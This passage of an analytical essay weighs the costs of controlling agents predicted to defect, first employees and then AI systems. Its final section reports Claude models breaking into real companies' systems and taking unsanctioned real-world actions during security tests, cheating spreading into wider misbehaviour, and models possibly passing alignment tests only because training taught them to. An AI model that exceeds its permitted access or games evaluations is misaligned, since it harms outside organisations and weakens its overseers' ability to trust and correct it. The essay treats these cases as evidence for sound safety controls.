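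An employer who forgot that the employee would react would calculate the total for the loose limit as (0.2 × 50) + 2 = 12 and wrongly think it better than doing nothing. An employer who has always imposed loose limits has seen half of the flagged employees defect. It may therefore think that doing nothing would cost 0.5 × 100 = 50 and that the limits save 23 per employee, when they actually lose the employer 7.

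Few predictors know *r*₁, but they can calculate the value above which acting is no longer worthwhile, (*r*₀*L*₀ − *c*)/*L*₁. This threshold is 18/30 = 0.6 for the strict limit and 18/50 = 0.36 for the loose one. An employer who fears that suspicion could raise the risk to 0.5, but not much further, can therefore impose the strict limit without knowing *r*₁ exactly.

The cost of checking everyone includes checks on people nobody suspects. If the software flags one employee in ten and each check costs 0.5, checking everyone costs 5 per flagged employee. But the checks also limit the damage the other nine can do. If each has a 2% risk of defecting, halving the loss saves another 9 × 0.02 × 50 = 9, which the table leaves out.

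### Targeting one agent or treating everyone alike

In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Schnedler and Vadovic proposed that people resent a restriction less if it isn't aimed only at them, or if it protects something that already belongs to the person imposing it. By the second idea, a lock on the till should cause less offence than a required minimum of unpaid overtime. Their experiments supported both ideas.

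*Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) tested fair procedure more directly, using a game like Falk and Kosfeld's with 464 participants. Before learning their roles, the two players could agree that whoever became the agent would give the principal 40 of the agent's 120 units. The transfer would be doubled, leaving each player with 80. Nothing enforced this agreement. Depending on the version of the game, one or both players then decided whether to impose a minimum transfer of 4 units.

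For pairs who had made the agreement, the table shows how the average amount passed on changed when the agent's partner chose the minimum.

| Who chose the minimum, and whom it covered | Change in units passed on |
|---|---|
| The principal chose it for the agent | −5.2 |
| One player chose it for the other, before they knew their roles | −9.1 |
| One player chose it for whoever became the agent | −2.3 (not statistically significant) |
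| It applied only if both players asked for it | +2.4 |

Deciding before the roles were known didn't help by itself, since the second version did at least as badly as the first. The smaller drop in the third version suggests that people mind a rule less when it also binds the person who made it. But this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. When Kessler and Leider compared each person's choices with and without the minimum, the estimated loss was nearly the same in the first version (2.9 units) as in the third (2.3 units).

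The +2.4 gain from consent is also measured against an average that some agents lowered. Agents who asked for a minimum gave less if their partner hadn't asked for one, possibly because they took this as a sign that the partner would have been stingy as the agent. When neither player asked for a minimum, agents passed on about 27 units, compared with 22.2 when the partner asked for one. Asking for consent therefore seems a good way to introduce a control, but people who already trust each other may do better without one.

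Among pairs with no agreement, imposing a minimum never significantly reduced what the principal received. Most agents in these pairs passed on 4 units or fewer anyway, so there was little goodwill to lose. A company therefore risks more by suddenly restricting a partner who has promised to cooperate than by writing the same restriction into a contract with a stranger.

People's reactions to an imposed minimum also varied with how often they imposed one themselves as principals, which a predictor can observe. Those who rarely did gave about 4.5 units less when a principal imposed one on them, while those who often did hardly reacted. A supervisor who audits their own team is probably less likely to resent an audit than a colleague who never checks anyone.

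Control can do harm even in a friendly relationship. In *Incentives and Group Identity* (2014), Masella, Meier and Zahn found hidden costs of control both within groups and between them. Agents reacted badly to control by a member of their own group because they hadn't expected it. Control by an outsider surprised them less, but they saw it as more hostile once the researchers accounted for the agents' expectations. A manager who has built a close team should therefore explain a new check before it starts, so that the team expects it.

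Targeting is still right in some cases, such as when one employee's account starts copying the whole customer database at night. Restricting everybody would then be slow and expensive, and would burden thousands of people to stop one. If targeting backfires, flagged people will defect more often than similar people in a hold-out group. When a general check fails, departures rise among people nobody suspected, and an employer who tracks only flagged employees will miss this.

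### Restricting or rewarding

A strong enough restriction can limit the damage even if the agent still defects. In a further experiment, Kessler and Leider raised the minimum from 4 units to 10. Among pairs with an agreement, a minimum chosen by the principal lowered the average only from 29.5 to 28.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some agents still reacted against it, but the higher minimum made up for most of what they withheld. As in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, the weaker restriction did more harm than the stronger one.

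A reward lowers the risk of defection but leaves the loss per defection at 100. Suppose a retention bonus costs 4 and lowers the employee's risk of leaving with the clients from 0.2 to 0.1. The expected total is then (0.1 × 100) + 4 = 14, slightly better than checking everyone. Without the bonus, the expected loss is 20, so the bonus is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below (20 − 4)/100 = 0.16. If the employee is leaving because of a partner's job abroad, the employer pays the bonus and still loses the clients.

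Rewards can also change who looks likely to leave. If staff notice that people who update their online profiles get pay rises, more of them will update their profiles. The number of flagged employees would then grow while resignations stayed the same. One remedy is to improve pay or training for everyone in a job with high turnover, so that nobody gains by appearing restless.

### Acting openly or quietly

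Acting secretly can avoid provoking an agent who never finds out. If the employer imposes the loose access limit without the employee noticing, the risk stays at 0.2 and the total is 12 instead of 27. But if the employee does find out, the secrecy raises the risk to 0.7 and the total to 37. With a probability *d* of discovery, the expected total is 12 + 25*d*. That is better than doing nothing only if *d* is below 0.32, and better than checking everyone only if it is below 0.12. Few office secrets are that unlikely to be discovered, especially when several managers know them.

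Telling the agent about the forecast is necessary for deterrence, and it also lets the agent correct a mistaken forecast. For example, an employee whose downloads look suspicious may be preparing a presentation that the software has no record of.

The main argument for secrecy is that a warning helps an agent who is determined to defect. An employer can often address this by announcing that it checks downloads without saying when. If defections rise soon after the announcement, acting openly has failed. When an employer acts quietly instead, the sign of failure is that employees start asking why their access has changed, and by then they will find an honest explanation harder to believe.

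### Deciding now or gathering evidence

Suppose the employer can't check everyone and doesn't know how people will react to the loose limit. It thinks the limit is equally likely to deter them, lowering the risk to 0.1, or to provoke them, raising it to 0.5. The totals are 7 and 27, with an average of 17, so imposing the limit looks better than doing nothing, which has a total of 20. But an employer who knew which reaction to expect would impose the limit only if it deterred people. The average would then be (7 + 20)/2 = 13.5, so finding out is worth up to 3.5 per flagged employee.

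If the software flags 500 people a year, the employer could leave 50 of them alone as a hold-out group. This costs 50 × 13 = 650 if the limit deters people. If the limit provokes them, those 50 people are better left alone, and the employer can save 500 × 7 = 3,500 in every later year by dropping the limit. The test is worth running unless one defection could do irreparable damage.

Evidence about a particular agent is harder to gather without affecting the agent. If an employer asks an employee's colleagues about the employee's loyalty, the employee will probably hear of it. Records the employer already holds are safer. The employer should also decide in advance what finding would change its mind and when it will stop looking, because a delay that produces no new evidence only postpones the decision.

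A predictor that has to act on weak evidence should prefer a step it can reverse. Suspending an employee's access for a month, unlike dismissing them, leaves them a chance to prove the forecast wrong. But lifting a restriction doesn't always undo the damage it did. When Israeli day-care centres fined parents for picking up their children late, lateness rose, and it stayed high after the fines ended. The predictor should therefore check whether behaviour recovers once the restriction is lifted. Telling the agent when the restriction will end may help, although an agent that intends to steal can then wait until that date.

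### Penalising people for what they haven't done

The table at the start of this section counts only the employer's losses. At a risk of 0.2, 80% of the employees it restricts would never have defected if left alone. If losing access deprives each of them of commissions and standing worth 5, the strict limit's total rises by 0.8 × 5 = 4, from 17 to 21, and doing nothing becomes the better choice. An employer that ignores this harm will restrict too many people.

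Some people would object to acting on a forecast even if it did more good than harm overall. Punishment is normally for something a person has done, and someone with a 50% risk of stealing hasn't stolen anything and may never steal. Defenders of early action can reply that a restriction isn't a punishment. We quarantine people who may carry a disease without blaming them, and insurers charge young drivers more before they have had an accident.

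The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it also limits what a predictor may do. Quarantine is acceptable partly because it lasts no longer than the danger and because the public can compensate people for lost wages. By the same standard, an employer may restrict access to the files at risk but should keep paying the employee in full and not reduce their chances of promotion, because anything harsher than protection requires is a penalty.

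The kind of evidence also matters, because an employee can stop copying files but can't easily shorten their commute. A score based on commuting therefore penalises them for something that isn't wrong and that they have little power to change. If the restriction drives someone to defect, their defection doesn't show that they deserved the restriction. The predictor shares responsibility for the defection, particularly if it knew that the restriction would provoke people.

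Secrecy makes these problems worse because people can't challenge a decision they don't know about. Still, an employer needn't disclose every score. Telling someone that software gives them a 28% chance of leaving could hurt them for no benefit if nobody plans to act on it. The employer's duty to explain begins when it acts on the score. A short delay may be justified if an explanation would let someone destroy evidence, but the employer should set the length of the delay at the start and have somebody outside the investigation approve it.

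### AI systems

With AI systems, the possible loss is very large and nobody has measured well how suspicion affects the risk, but the break-even calculation still helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of $1,000,000, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $1,000. Isolating the model from the internet and from important systems costs $50 and cuts the loss to $100,000. This is worthwhile unless it raises the risk above 950/100,000 = 0.95%, more than nine times the original risk. A weak monitor that also costs $50 but cuts the loss only to $900,000 stops being worthwhile if the risk rises by about 6%, from 0.1% to 0.106%.

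Strong controls leave a developer much more room for a bad reaction than weak ones, which leave almost none. Even strong controls leave limited room, because small changes in training can have large effects. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, inoculation prompting, which changes one line of the training instructions, changed the amount of wider misbehaviour by a factor of four to ten. But a developer can isolate a model without changing its training, so it should be more willing to restrict what the model can reach than to train it on the assumption that it will cheat.

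The alternative is to trust the model and do without such controls. A developer might justify this with a document like Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both undetected and pervasive. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

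METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

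Trusting a model because it can't yet do much harm is reasonable only while that remains true. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* again judged that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If a developer adds controls only after seeing evidence of bad intentions, its models may by then be capable of serious damage.

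Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. The reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but this was an informed judgement about Anthropic's evidence, not an independent test of the models.

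Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and rival companies can copy what works. A developer deciding how far to trust a model would then be less uncertain about both the risk of defection if nothing is done and the effect of acting.

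Recent incidents show why restrictions are useful even when nobody can tell whether a model meant harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. Blocking internet access would have prevented the outside damage in all these cases, whether the cause was a misunderstanding or a disregard for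 limits.

Such a restriction also needn't single out a suspected model. A developer can isolate every model during dangerous tests, just as a laboratory requires everyone to wear gloves, and can truthfully describe this as routine.

The developer then has to look for signs of failure, and finding none is weak reassurance if the search is poor. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests in which models had internet access. The fourth break-in happened during those tests, and Anthropic found it only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious. This result is more reassuring, but it still depends on one Claude model recognising misconduct by another.
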